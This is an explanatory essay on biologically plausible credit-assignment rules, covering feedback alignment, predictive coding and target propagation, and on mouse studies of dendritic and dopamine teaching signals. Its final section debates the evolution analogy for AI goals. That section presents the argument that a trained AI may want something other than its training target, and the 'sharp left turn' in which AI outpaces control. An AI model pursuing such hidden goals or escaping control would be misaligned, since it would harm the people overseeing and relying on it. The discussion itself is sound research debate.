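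Backpropagation also alternates between a forward and a backward pass, whereas real neurons receive signals from higher and lower levels all the time. In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018) wrote that they knew of no evidence that straightforwardly supports separate phases in the brain.

Errors can also be negative, while a neuron can't fire a negative number of spikes. It could signal a negative error by firing below its usual rate, but *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* (Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards, 2017) explains that this would become unreliable as learning brings errors close to zero. Random variation in firing would then flip the signal's sign more often, weakening synapses that should strengthen.

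### A random weight in place of the right one

Lillicrap and colleagues dealt with weight transport by using the wrong weight. On the two-weight network, the two rules for w1 are:

backpropagation: change in w1 = learning rate × e × w2 × x

feedback alignment: change in w1 = learning rate × e × b × x

Here e is the target minus the output, and b is a random number chosen before training and never changed. The rule for w2 stays the same because it uses only the error and the hidden activity.

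This example starts from the same point as before, with w1 = 2, w2 = 0.5, an output of 1 and a target of 3. If b = 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, w1 rises by 0.2 instead of the 0.1 that backpropagation would give. Both methods raise w2 by 0.4. The output rises to 1.98, then to 2.59 and 2.86 over the next two updates. It approaches the target even though the changes in w1 are the wrong size, because they have the right sign.

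Now suppose that b = −1. The first update lowers w1 to 1.8, although raising it would have helped. The output still improves at first, thanks to w2, but w1 keeps falling:

| Updates | w1 | w2 | Output (target 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 0.90 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 1.66 | 1.15 | 1.91 |
| 6 | 1.29 | 1.71 | 2.21 |
| 16 | 0.07 | 2.63 | 0.18 |
| 20 | −1.55 | 1.78 | −2.76 |
| 24 | −2.93 | −1.01 | 2.96 |

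After twenty updates the network is much worse than when it started. Four updates later it has nearly solved the problem, and both weights are negative. Because b is fixed, w2 changed sign to match it.

This happens because b affects w1, and w1 affects how w2 changes. Each update adds a multiple of b × e × x to w1. The change in w2 is proportional to e × h, and h is w1 × x. So the part of w1 that came from b contributes roughly b × e² × x² to w2, as long as the error keeps its sign. A square can't be negative, so this contribution pushes w2 toward the sign of b. For very small steps, w2 − w1²/(2b) stays constant throughout training. If b is negative, w2 therefore rises as w1 moves toward zero, then falls after w1 crosses it.

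The detour was long because w1 started at a large value unrelated to b. Lillicrap and colleagues started their linear networks with weights between −0.01 and 0.01, small enough for the trace of b to outweigh them quickly.

In a full network, w2 becomes a table of weights W, and b becomes a table of random weights B. The feedback is useful if eᵀWBe is positive on average. Geometrically, this means the signal reaching the hidden neurons is within 90 degrees of the signal backpropagation would send. With only two weights, the condition is that w2 and b have the same sign.

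Lillicrap and colleagues measured this angle in a network with 30 inputs, 20 hidden units and 10 outputs. It started near 90 degrees and soon shrank, but never reached zero. The loss fell as quickly as with backpropagation, and faster than with node perturbation. In another experiment, they trained only the lower weights, then only the upper weights, then only the lower weights again. Training the lower weights was effective only in the last stage, after information about B had reached the upper weights.

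On handwritten digits, feedback alignment had an error of 2.1% and backpropagation 2.4%, even though the researchers had tuned the learning settings for backpropagation. A larger network of randomly spiking units, with the forward and backward pathways running at once, reached 1.8%. So neither exact weight matching nor a separate backward phase is necessary, at least for networks of this size on tasks of this difficulty. The method still needs a vectorized teaching signal, with a channel that carries signed errors to each hidden neuron.

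### Errors in the branches of a neuron

Guerguiev and colleagues looked for that channel inside the neuron. Pyramidal neurons, the most common type in the cortex, have two sets of input branches, or dendrites. Sensory input arrives mainly at the basal dendrites, close to the cell body. Feedback from higher areas arrives at the apical dendrites, which are far enough away to be nearly separate electrically. Strong apical input can set off a plateau potential, a long rise in voltage that can trigger a burst of spikes and change the cell's synapses.

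In their model, each hidden neuron averages its apical voltage over 20 to 30 milliseconds while the network receives an image. Then a teaching current pushes the output neurons toward the right answer, and the hidden neurons average again. The difference between the two plateau potentials indicates whether the neuron should have been more or less active, and no neuron has to fire at a negative rate. The feedback weights are random, so the signal only approximates the gradient, and the model still has two phases. With 500 hidden neurons, it learned to classify digits better than a network with no hidden layer. This shows that credit was reaching the hidden layer, but outperforming such a network is a weak test.

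Alexandre Payeur and colleagues developed the burst idea further in 2021. In their scheme, the rate of a neuron's firing events carries the forward signal and the share of those events that are bursts carries the feedback, so a single neuron can send both at once. Synapses strengthen when bursts are more frequent than usual and weaken when they are less frequent. The burst signal matches the gradient only to the extent that the feedback weights match the forward ones.

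In *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, Galloni, Peddada and colleagues (2025) add inhibitory neurons that learn to cancel the feedback an apical dendrite ordinarily receives. When a target nudges the output, the feedback changes, and the part that the inhibition doesn't cancel is the error. This remainder approaches the true gradient if the cancellation is accurate and the backward weights match the forward ones. When the researchers left the inputs to these inhibitory neurons at random values, cancellation failed and the updates aligned poorly with the gradient.

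*A Cortical Motif for Learning with Vectorized Errors* (Liao, Ziyin and colleagues, 2026) describes a network in which errors travel through a second stream of neurons, and every connection within and between the streams can learn. The paper proves that the updates approximate the gradient multiplied by a positive semidefinite matrix, which can stretch or shrink the gradient in different directions but can't point the update toward higher loss. The proof assumes that activity in the feedback stream is already a stable linear transformation of the backpropagation error, so much of the evidence that the stream can reach this state has to come from simulations. In those simulations, replacing the neuron-specific errors with one number per layer made learning substantially worse.

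### Letting the network settle

Another family of methods replaces error signals with changes in ordinary activity. These methods nudge the output slightly toward its target, let the change spread backward, and compare each neuron's activity before and after. The supplement to *Backpropagation and the brain* (Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues, 2020) explains that this can work because, for a small nudge, the changes in earlier layers carry the derivative that backpropagation would have calculated.

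Predictive coding began as a theory of perception in which each level of the brain predicts activity at the level below and passes on only the errors. To apply it to the two-weight network, we can run the predictions from input to output, hold the output at the target of 3 and let the hidden value h move. There are two prediction errors, h − w1·x and 3 − w2·h, and h settles at 2.8, where the sum of their squares is smallest, leaving errors of 0.8 and 1.6. Each weight then changes in proportion to the error at its output end times the activity at its input end, which gives (0.8, 4.48), compared with (1, 4) for gradient descent.

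Those are close but not equal. If the output error is weighted a hundredth as much, h barely moves from 2, and the changes, scaled back up, are (0.998, 4.01). So predictive coding recovers the gradient when the target has only a weak effect on the hidden activity and the network has time to settle. The output error acts on h through the forward weight w2, so the simple version still requires weight transport. Settling also takes many iterations, where ordinary training needs one backward pass. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn* (2021), Beren Millidge, who worked on these networks, said a brain would hardly have time for a hundred iterations with a tiger leaping at it, though rough answers come sooner.

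Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2017, uses connections that work in both directions. With our starting weights, a two-way linear network settles at h = 2.67 and y = 1.33. Weakly pulling the output y toward 3 makes the network settle at slightly different values. For each weight, the method multiplies the activities at its two ends, once before the pull and once after, and divides the change in this product by the strength of the pull. A strength of 0.1 gives (0.98, 6.73) for the two weights, and a strength of 0.01 gives (1.10, 7.33). These estimates approach the exact answer for this two-way network, (1.11, 7.41), as the strength approaches zero.

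The network must settle fully both times, and each connection must have the same strength in both directions. Guerguiev and colleagues regard this symmetry as essentially weight transport. A very weak pull would also be hard to detect among noisy neurons, which suggests a real brain would have to accept some inaccuracy.

Target propagation computes the hidden value that would have produced the right answer, using backward connections that learn to undo what the forward connections do. Since w2 = 0.5, the hidden value would have to be 6 for the output to be 3. The actual value is 2, so w1 rises in proportion to the difference of 4, while backpropagation would use 1. In effect, target propagation divides the error by w2, while backpropagation multiplies the error by w2. In larger networks this changes the direction of the update as well as its size. For linear layers that can be inverted, the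 two methods agree only if the weight table is orthogonal, meaning that its inverse is the same table with rows and columns swapped.

Another problem, which Bartunov and colleagues point out, is that plain target propagation gives every picture of a dog the same target output and therefore the same target in every hidden layer, however different the pictures look. Difference target propagation helps by adding a correction for the imperfect inverse, but its standard version used an exact gradient for the next-to-last layer. When Bartunov and colleagues removed that gradient, performance dropped.

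### Prospective configuration

Yuhang Song, Millidge and colleagues argued in 2024 that a departure from the gradient can be an advantage, rather than an error to reduce as in all of these methods. In what they call prospective configuration, neurons first settle into the activity that the network should have after learning, and the synapses then change to make that activity easier to produce. This settling moved h from 2 to 2.8 in the predictive coding example. Weakening the target's influence to recover the gradient would remove the effect.

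Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it can't hear the water because its ear is injured, but it should still expect to smell the salmon.

Suppose a hidden value of 1 feeds two outputs, sound and smell, and all weights equal 1. The network predicts 1 for both outputs, but the actual values are 0 for sound and 1 for smell. Backpropagation lowers the weight to sound and also the weight into the hidden value, which both outputs share. When the predicted sound has fallen to 0.85, the predicted smell has fallen to 0.92. Under prospective configuration, the hidden value settles at ⅔ before the weights change. The smell prediction is then too low, so the weight to smell rises and compensates for much of the change. An update that lowers the predicted sound to 0.85 leaves the predicted smell at 0.97.

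Song and colleagues report that this way of learning is more efficient in many situations that animals face, such as learning from few examples or in a changing environment, and that it reproduces patterns from learning experiments in people and rats. If brains work this way, distance from the backpropagation gradient is a poor measure of how well they learn. It would still measure how much their learning differs from backpropagation, since the bear and a network trained by backpropagation would form different expectations from the same experience.

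### From digits to photographs

Many methods work on handwritten digits, which are easy to classify, but ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, is much harder. Bartunov and colleagues were the first to test these methods at that scale, and they called their results largely negative. They used networks without shared weights, because real neurons have no known way to keep their synapses identical. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2018) replied within months in *Biologically-Plausible Learning Algorithms Can Scale to Large Datasets*. They used standard image networks and a method called sign-symmetry, in which each feedback weight has the same sign as its forward weight but not the same size. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a recent survey by Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), lists a result even closer to backpropagation's for product feedback alignment, which sends errors back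 through a product of weight tables.

| Method | Network | Error on ImageNet | Backpropagation, same network | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference target propagation | no shared weights | 98.3% | 71.4% | Bartunov and colleagues |
| Feedback alignment | no shared weights | 93.1% | 71.4% | Bartunov and colleagues |
| Feedback alignment | ResNet-18 | 90.5% | 33.1% | Xiao and colleagues |
| Sign-symmetry | ResNet-18 | 37.9% | 33.1% | Xiao and colleagues |
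| Sign-symmetry | AlexNet | 47.6% | 49.2% | Xiao and colleagues |
| Product feedback alignment | ResNet-18 | 30.7–31.5% | 30.3% | Al Mubasher and Awad |

Random guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time, so difference target propagation had learned very little. Plain feedback alignment did badly in both studies. Its error on ResNet-18 was 90.5%, which fell to 73.0% when the last layer alone used exact gradients. Sign-symmetry, which uses only the signs of the forward weights, slightly beat backpropagation on AlexNet. On ResNet-18, its error was more than 50 percentage points lower than plain feedback alignment's. This fits the two-weight example, where the wrong sign caused the whole problem. But the signs of the feedback weights must somehow stay matched to those of the forward weights. Xiao and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that chemical signals could guide the wiring.

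Depth is the other obstacle. Earlier versions of predictive coding had struggled in very deep networks. In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) trained predictive coding networks of up to 128 layers, but only on simple classification tasks. In *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment*, Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath (2026) trace the poor scaling of feedback alignment partly to error signals that vary in too few independent directions. Their remedies raised ResNet-18's accuracy by 9 percentage points on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories.

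Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* that the fixed feedback itself is the problem. A hidden neuron's effect on the output can be positive for one image and negative for another, because it depends on which other neurons are active. No constant feedback weight can be right in both cases, and the mismatch grows with the number of layers between the neuron and the output. They therefore give each layer a small network that learns to predict the final answer, and use that network's derivative as feedback.

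On CIFAR-100 with AlexNet, this reached 61.7% accuracy, against 61.3% for backpropagation. With ResNet-32 and separate feedback to each layer, it reached 50.5%, compared with 15.2% for random direct feedback and 68.0% for backpropagation. The method therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between them but still fell 17.5 percentage points short of backpropagation. Calculating the derivative of the small network also requires that network's own weights, so the method still needs weight transport, though over a shorter distance. This matters for anyone proposing the method as a model of the brain, but not much for engineers who want to train layers in parallel.

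On CIFAR-10, an easier, ten-category relative of CIFAR-100, Liao and colleagues report 51.9% accuracy for their two-stream circuit, compared with 50.4% for gradient descent and 47.9% for feedback alignment. But Lin and colleagues' ResNet-32, trained with backpropagation, gets 92.2% on the same dataset. Matching gradient descent in a network that can't do the task well is weak evidence that the circuit would match it in one that can.

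### Bias and scale

In July 2026, Millidge offered a general explanation for these disappointments. Satisfying biological constraints makes most of the proposed rules optimize something slightly different from the intended objective. This bias does little harm at small scale and can even help, but at large scale it makes the methods fail.

Averaging removes the noise of weight perturbation but not the bias of feedback alignment. In the two-weight network, feedback alignment makes the change in w1 equal to b/w2 times the correct change. Repeating the same example a million times at the same weights would give the same wrong change each time.

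Sign-symmetry and product feedback alignment are counterexamples to the strongest form of the claim, that a biologically motivated rule must have too much bias. Both avoid copying the forward weights exactly, and both came within a few percentage points of backpropagation on ImageNet. They do this by carrying more information about the forward weights than plain feedback alignment does, so they also support the idea that bias is what matters. The evidence extends only to networks the size of ResNet-18, which has about 12 million weights, and Al Mubasher and Awad found that the largest demonstrated systems still rely on backpropagation or close relatives of it.

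Part of that lead may come from decades of tuning. Xiao and colleagues used network designs and settings that other researchers had optimized for backpropagation, and Al Mubasher and Awad add that today's chips are better suited to its large, dense calculations than to sparse local updates. Still, plain feedback alignment's 90% error on a network that sign-symmetry can train suggests that bias does harm at scale.

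Millidge suggests, as a solution, an unbiased rule that fits biology, even if it is far noisier than backpropagation, in the hope that the brain's scale makes up for the noise. Scale may not help, because the noise of perturbation methods grows with the network's size and an animal has a limited number of trials.

### Where the target comes from

Every rule here starts from a target for the output, which a researcher supplies in an experiment. Guerguiev and colleagues say it is unknown whether the brain has teaching signals like the one in their model, though there is evidence that animals represent the outcomes they want. Lillicrap and colleagues suggest that the senses can supply targets. A brain can predict what it will see next, or how a movement will turn out, and learn from the difference between the prediction and the result. An accurate learning rule with such a target would produce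 good predictions and accurate movements, but that alone wouldn't determine what the animal wants to do with them.

Rewards influence what an animal pursues more directly, but a reward is a scalar and gives no target for individual neurons. The neuroscientist Pieter Roelfsema proposes that when an animal chooses an action, feedback from attention marks the neurons responsible for it. If the result is better than expected, dopamine spreads widely through the brain, but only the marked neurons change their synapses. Roelfsema told Quanta Magazine that this gives basically the same equation as backpropagation, and that learning is only two to three times slower.

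To find out which learning rule a brain uses, neuroscientists would need to recognize it from recordings. Daniel Yamins and colleagues at Stanford tried this on 1,056 artificial networks whose learning rules they already knew, and found that they could identify the type of rule from just the activity of a subset of neurons over time.

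## Mice learning to control a few of their own neurons

Yamins and colleagues could check their answers because they had built the networks themselves. Researchers studying an animal usually couldn't recognize a correct teaching signal even if they had recorded one. The signal should push a neuron's activity in the direction that improves performance, and for almost any neuron in almost any task, nobody knows which direction that is. In MIT's account of the research, the neuroscientist Valerio Francioni gives the example of someone learning the piano. Recordings would show brain changes that accompany better playing, but they wouldn't show which neurons to excite or quiet to improve it.

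In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by deciding what each neuron should do. A brain-computer interface turns recorded brain activity into an effect outside the body. In this one, the activity of a few neurons in a mouse's cortex rotated a striped pattern on a screen, and the mouse received a drop of sugar water when the pattern rotated far enough. Nature published the study in February 2026, but the numbers below come from the January 2025 preprint.

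### A task with a known answer

The researchers trained six mice. In each one they picked eight or ten active pyramidal neurons in layer 5 of the retrosplenial cortex, a region toward the back of the brain. A random number generator split these neurons into two equal groups, P+ and P−, which lay intermingled in the tissue. The pattern's angle depended on the difference between them:

control signal = average activity of P+ − average activity of P−

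A higher signal turned the pattern from vertical toward horizontal in steps of 15 degrees, and the mouse had 28 seconds to make it horizontal. The researchers set the target at a level the neurons' ordinary activity would have reached in about half of all trials. Becoming more alert wouldn't help much, because extra activity in both groups cancels out.

With four neurons per group, raising one P+ neuron's activity by 1 raises the control signal by ¼, and raising one P− neuron's activity by 1 lowers it by ¼. If we ignore the neurons' effects on each other, these numbers are the gradient of the control signal. A correct vectorized signal would therefore have opposite signs in the two groups.

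The mice succeeded in 63% of trials over the first eight days and 80% over the next six. They did it mainly by quieting the P− neurons, while the P+ neurons stayed about as active as before. Following the gradient of the control signal would have raised P+ activity as much as it lowered P− activity, so the change in the two groups' average activity was about 45 degrees away from that gradient. The mice's learning rule could still be accurate. Francioni and colleagues point out that quieting neurons saves energy, and if a brain also minimizes energy use, the gradient of its full objective differs from the gradient of the control signal.

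### Looking for the signal in the dendrites

Francioni and colleagues set four criteria for a vectorized teaching signal in the dendrites:

- Activity in a neuron's dendrites contains information that activity in its cell body does not.
- The information concerns performance, such as reward or error.
- It depends on what that particular neuron contributes to the task.
- Disrupting it impairs learning.

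The mice's neurons carried a protein that glows when calcium levels rise, as they do when a neuron is active. A microscope recorded each neuron at two depths, once near the cell body and once high on the apical trunk, just below the point where it branches. In models such as that of Guerguiev and colleagues, feedback arrives at this upper part of the neuron. Bursts of activity nearly always occurred in both places at once, but their relative sizes varied a lot. For each neuron, the researchers fitted a line that predicted the size of a burst in the dendrite from its size at the cell body. If the line predicts 10 and the dendrite shows 12, the residual is +2 and the dendrite has amplified the burst. By construction, the residuals are uncorrelated with the size of the burst at the cell body.

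On the first criterion, activity in the surrounding neurons predicted whether an event would be amplified or weakened for about 20% of 466 neurons. For those neurons, the predictions were right 61% of the time, against 50% by chance. For the second criterion, the researchers trained a classifier on the residuals of all the neurons in view. It distinguished rewarded from unrewarded trials with 63% accuracy in the two seconds after the outcome and 57% in the two seconds before it. The measured signals are weak, but those in the brain may be more reliable, because calcium imaging is slow and noisy.

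The third criterion is the one that separates a vectorized signal from a scalar one. The researchers compared periods when the pattern was turning toward the target with periods when it was turning away. The table gives the average residuals, in standard deviations:

| Group | Error falling | Error rising | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| P+ | 0.005 | −0.10 | about −0.05 |
| P− | −0.14 | 0.05 | about −0.05 |

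The dendrites of P+ neurons were relatively amplified and those of P− neurons relatively weakened when the error was falling, and the pattern reversed when it was rising. The differences were small, about 0.15 standard deviations, but the pattern appeared in all six mice. A broadcast signal would have moved both groups in the same direction.

The dendritic signals might cause the changes in error rather than respond to them. Extra input to a P+ neuron's dendrites could make the neuron more active, which would turn the pattern toward the target and reduce the error without teaching the neuron anything. Francioni and colleagues repeated the comparison using only neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both kinds of period, and the opposite signals remained. This is evidence against that explanation, though the researchers acknowledge that the dendrites could still help control the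 pattern from moment to moment.

Neurons outside both groups had no direct effect on the pattern, yet those whose activity was correlated with P+ or P− showed the corresponding dendritic signals. This result is harder to interpret, because these neurons might have influenced the pattern indirectly, through their connections, or the signals might partly reflect correlation instead of causal contribution. In the second case, neurons would get credit merely for being active at the right time.

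### Inhibiting the dendrites

To test the fourth criterion, the researchers used light in a second set of mice to activate a class of inhibitory neurons in the top layer of the cortex that suppresses apical dendrites. The opposite signals in P+ and P− disappeared, and the classifier could no longer predict reward or outcome. These mice had success rates of 51% early in training and 56% late, compared with 80% for the other mice.

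But besides affecting the dendritic signals, the light reduced the rate of events at the cell bodies by about four fifths, from 0.028 to 0.0059 on the preprint's scale. The researchers set the target from a recording made with the light on, so the quieter neurons could still reach it by chance. But less activity gives synapses fewer chances to change, whatever learning rule they follow. The light was also on whenever these mice did the task, so the experiment can't distinguish whether they failed to learn or learned but couldn't perform. It shows that the mice needed something the light disrupted, which may or may not have been the teaching signal.

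### A signal that follows the change in error

In textbook backpropagation, the signal depends on the current error. Suppose the pattern is 30 degrees short of the target at two moments, once while turning toward it and once while turning away. Backpropagation would send a P+ neuron the same signal both times, since the error is the same and more P+ activity would reduce it. Francioni and colleagues instead found dendritic signals that depended on whether the error was rising or falling. They think this could fit some alternatives to backpropagation, including difference target propagation.

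It also makes the signal hard to learn from directly. If both kinds of period are weighted equally, the averages for P+ and P− are nearly equal (last column of the table). A rule that changed synapses in proportion to the dendritic signal alone would therefore change both groups in almost the same way, although one should become more active and the other less.

Multiplying the dendritic signal by a brain-wide signal that was positive while things improved and negative while they got worse would give averages of about +0.05 for P+ and −0.10 for P−, which have the correct signs. In Roelfsema's similar proposal, feedback marks the responsible neurons and dopamine indicates whether things went well or badly. It is unknown whether the mice's brains combine signals this way. Francioni and colleagues did not record dopamine, and they don't know whether the dendritic signals come from higher areas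 of the cortex, from chemicals such as dopamine or from local circuits. They note that earlier experiments found that dopamine was involved in learning to use such brain-computer interfaces.

### Dopamine as a broadcast

Dopamine is the best-known candidate for a scalar teaching signal. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* describes the standard account, in which dopamine neurons become more active than usual when a reward exceeds expectation, stay as active as usual when the animal fully predicted the reward, and become less active when an expected reward doesn't arrive. If a mouse expects a reward worth 0.8 on average, the signal is +0.2 when it gets a reward worth 1 and −0.8 when it gets nothing.

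The anatomy of dopamine neurons suits broadcasting one signal to many neurons. A review of Parkinson's treatments, *Emerging regenerative medicine and tissue engineering strategies for Parkinson's disease*, cites work in rodents on the striatum, a region deep in the brain that is important for learning from reward. A single dopamine neuron reaches about 75,000 striatal neurons, or 2.7% of those on one side of the brain, and 95 to 194 dopamine neurons influence each striatal neuron. This much overlap would make it hard to send a separate signal to one striatal neuron. Harnett, who led the mouse study, told MIT that learning from a broadcast signal works but is inefficient, because all the neurons and synapses get basically one signal.

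Describing dopamine as one signal is too simple, though. Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, trained 40 mice to turn a wheel toward a striped pattern that appeared on the left or right of a screen. Thirty learned the task, some by responding to patterns on one side only and choosing the other side whenever they didn't see one, which was just as accurate. In these mice, dopamine in part of the striatum rose in response to patterns on the side they used, and hardly at all to patterns on the other. Artificially changing the dopamine also affected only some of the associations, whereas a standard prediction error should affect all of them. To reproduce this, the researchers needed a model network with several teaching signals, each changing a different subset of the weights.

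Dopamine also signals things other than rewards. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that in rats it also tracked errors in predicting cues that had no value to the animal at the time. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, describe a dopamine signal for errors in predicting actions. Theorists disagree about how to interpret this variety. *Correctness is its own reward* lists proposals in which different dopamine neurons carry errors about different parts of the range of possible rewards, errors about different aspects of the cortex's activity, or even gradients. Dopamine seems to broadcast several signals rather than one, but far fewer than one per neuron.

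Neuroscientists already had evidence of more specific teaching signals in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that fine-tunes movement. Each of its main output neurons typically receives input from a single climbing fiber, and the review *Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning* describes the error signals these fibers carry. Harnett's later wording, "in the cortex", is therefore more defensible than the preprint's claim to present the first biological evidence of a vectorized teaching signal in the brain.

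### Rules at the synapse

Francioni and colleagues measured signals in dendrites but not changes in synapses. William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama measured synaptic changes instead, following individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice that were learning a movement. Their abstract, which appears in Carboncopies Foundation's *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules across dendritic compartments* (2025), reports that a single neuron uses at least two rules for changing its synapses. Synapses on its basal dendrites, near the cell body, tended to strengthen if they were active when the neuron fired. Synapses on its apical dendrites tended to strengthen if they were active together with neighboring synapses. When the researchers blocked the neuron's firing, basal synapses strengthened less but apical ones were unaffected.

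Both rules are local, and neither contains an error term. In UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns*, Komiyama says the finding fundamentally changes how we understand credit assignment. That seems premature. Separate rules would help a neuron that receives sensory input in one set of branches and feedback in another, as several of the models require, but the experiment didn't test whether the apical inputs carried errors. In *Thanks for the memories*, Wright and Komiyama write that they don't know exactly why or how the rules differ.

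In July 2026, Asako Noguchi, Satoshi Terada and colleagues added evidence from the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation. They recorded voltage, which changes much faster than calcium, in mice exploring a virtual environment for drops of water. When the researchers moved the reward, the cell bodies adjusted quickly while some dendrites kept their old patterns, according to UT Southwestern's *Dendrites may be key to learning and memory, study suggests* (2026). In a new environment, some dendrites changed first and the cell bodies followed.

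Dendrites that change before the cell body could be guiding it, but they could do so without an error signal. Eilif Muller, a neuroscientist outside the study, said in *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* (Mesa, 2026) that the results suggest learning in dendrites starts out unsupervised, meaning without a target. In simulations by Muller's group, distant synapses strengthened whenever enough of them were active together, much as Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama had observed. Another outside researcher, Gabrielle Girardeau, cautioned that neurons in this part of the hippocampus are so densely interconnected that a dendrite's apparent independence could come from the surrounding network.

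### One neuron among hundreds

Daie, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning*, made the credit assignment problem harder by tying the reward to a single neuron. Whenever that neuron became active enough, a motor moved a water spout toward the mouse. The researchers recorded a median of 481 neurons at a time and chose a new one to control the spout each day. Within 40 trials, which took minutes, the chosen neuron's average response roughly doubled. Its increase was typically larger than those of 86% of the other neurons.

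Node perturbation could produce such selective learning with only a broadcast scalar reward, without a neuron-specific teaching signal, if the neurons fluctuate independently. After 40 rewarded trials, the chosen neuron would have received 40 pushes in the same direction. The pushes to any other neuron would be random and mostly cancel, leaving a net push of about √40, or 6. Real neurons fluctuate together, which makes the chosen one harder to single out, but the speed of learning alone doesn't rule out a scalar signal.

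Daie and colleagues also stimulated groups of neurons with light, before and after learning, to see how strongly they influenced others nearby. Pairs whose activity became more correlated during learning tended to become more strongly connected, although the relationship was weak (a correlation of 0.06 over 82,000 pairs). The changes were mostly among neurons that were active before the trial began and seemed to prepare the network for it. The researchers had expected them to favor connections among neurons that were active just before the reward. They leave open two explanations. A precise teaching signal might have targeted the preparatory neurons because changing them has a large effect on what follows, or the synapses of these neurons might simply change more easily than others.

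The evidence for neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex therefore rests mostly on the opposite dendritic signals in P+ and P− neurons. These recordings do not directly support exact gradients, which require signals of the right size as well as the right sign. Every neuron in a group had the same influence on the pattern, so the experiment could test only the signs. Researchers could test the sizes by giving one P+ neuron three times as much influence on the pattern as another and checking whether its dendritic signal becomes three times as large.

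## Human values as a product of both selection and brain learning

The mice in the brain-computer interface experiment learned over two weeks to turn a striped pattern on a screen because a drop of sugar water followed. Natural selection had already given mice a liking for sugar, and each animal's brain learned how to get more of it. Many human motives also come from both selection and learning. People who treat humans as a precedent for AI disagree about whether AI training resembles the selection of genes or the learning of brains.

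### The argument from evolution

The case for looking to selection has five steps:

1. Natural selection optimized our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, an organism's success in spreading its genes, counting its effect on the reproduction of relatives.
2. Humans came to want other things, such as sex, sweet food and friends, and pursue them even when this leaves them with fewer descendants. Contraception is the stock example.
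3. So optimizing a system for a target, even for a very long time, doesn't ensure that the system will want that target.
4. Training an AI also optimizes it for a target, by adjusting numbers whose effects nobody fully understands.
5. So an AI that scores well in training may want something other than what its developers trained it for.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in chapter 4, "You Don't Get What You Train For", of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, they warn against the intuition that developers who keep selecting for friendly responses will end up with a friendly AI. Soares gave a short version of the argument on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Our ancestors' enjoyment of sugary and fatty food led them to eat healthily, but with better technology, the same enjoyment led to Oreos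 and Doritos. People had always pursued something slightly different from what was good for them, and technology made the difference large.

One example is enough to support step 3, which denies a general rule, but it can't show how often or how badly the rule fails. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) reads the book as making a stronger claim, that we can predict little about what a mind will want in other circumstances from how it evolved or was trained. The conclusion in the book's title also requires that developers miss some of the mismatches or fail to repair them, and that some mismatches appear only when an AI gains options it never had in training.

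Contraception is a better example than sucralose because it separates sex from reproduction itself. The book says nobody could have predicted that humans would like sucralose, a sweetener without calories. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* replies that selection's target was reproduction, not calories. Where food is plentiful, too much sugar harms health and fertility, so sucralose may bring people closer to the target. That seems right. Sucralose shows that people seek sweetness for its own sake, but it doesn't show that this leaves them with fewer descendants.

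### Genes that build learners

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) objects to step 4. (The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point at which AI abilities suddenly advance beyond the methods for keeping AI under control.) Selection adjusted genomes, which don't have wants. A genome builds a brain with reward circuits and rules for changing synapses, and the wants form as that brain learns. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts the network that will later act.

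Pope estimates that a brain making two updates per second would make about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one. Death then erases everything the brain learned except what it passed on through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 is passed on, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. Counting updates is a crude way to compare learning, since an update could carry very little information, but even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, culture would still advance faster than genes.

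Pope also points out that no individual was "trained" on the savannah and then "deployed" in the modern world, as the usual story about evolution implies. A forager and an office worker each started with an untrained brain and learned from the world around them, so the human example compares two training runs with similar code and different data. One would expect two such runs to differ more than a single trained network does across situations.

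Selection also had almost no chance of producing a direct desire for genetic fitness. None of our ancestors had the concept, so they couldn't differ in how much they cared about it, and selection can't act on a trait that doesn't vary. A language model, by contrast, can form concepts of honesty and harm because its training text is full of discussions of them. Training can then affect how those concepts influence its behavior, though the model could still fully understand honesty without caring about it.

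In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggests a different comparison, in which engineers take the place of evolution. The program they write corresponds to the genome, training to a lifetime of learning, and the trained network's behavior to an adult's. Byrnes still expects very difficult problems with an AI's goals under either comparison. His comparison is also inexact, because people keep learning while they work on a problem, whereas a network such as GPT-3 answers questions without changing its weights.

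Buckman instead compares training to evolution, because both slowly compress a huge amount of experience, and compares using the trained network to a lifetime, because a model can pick up new information within a conversation. If this is right, AI training has two levels and Pope's objection is much weaker. The comparison fits how models learn facts better than how they acquire motives, because developers train a chatbot's character into its weights before any conversation starts, while a newborn has yet to acquire most of what an adult cares about.

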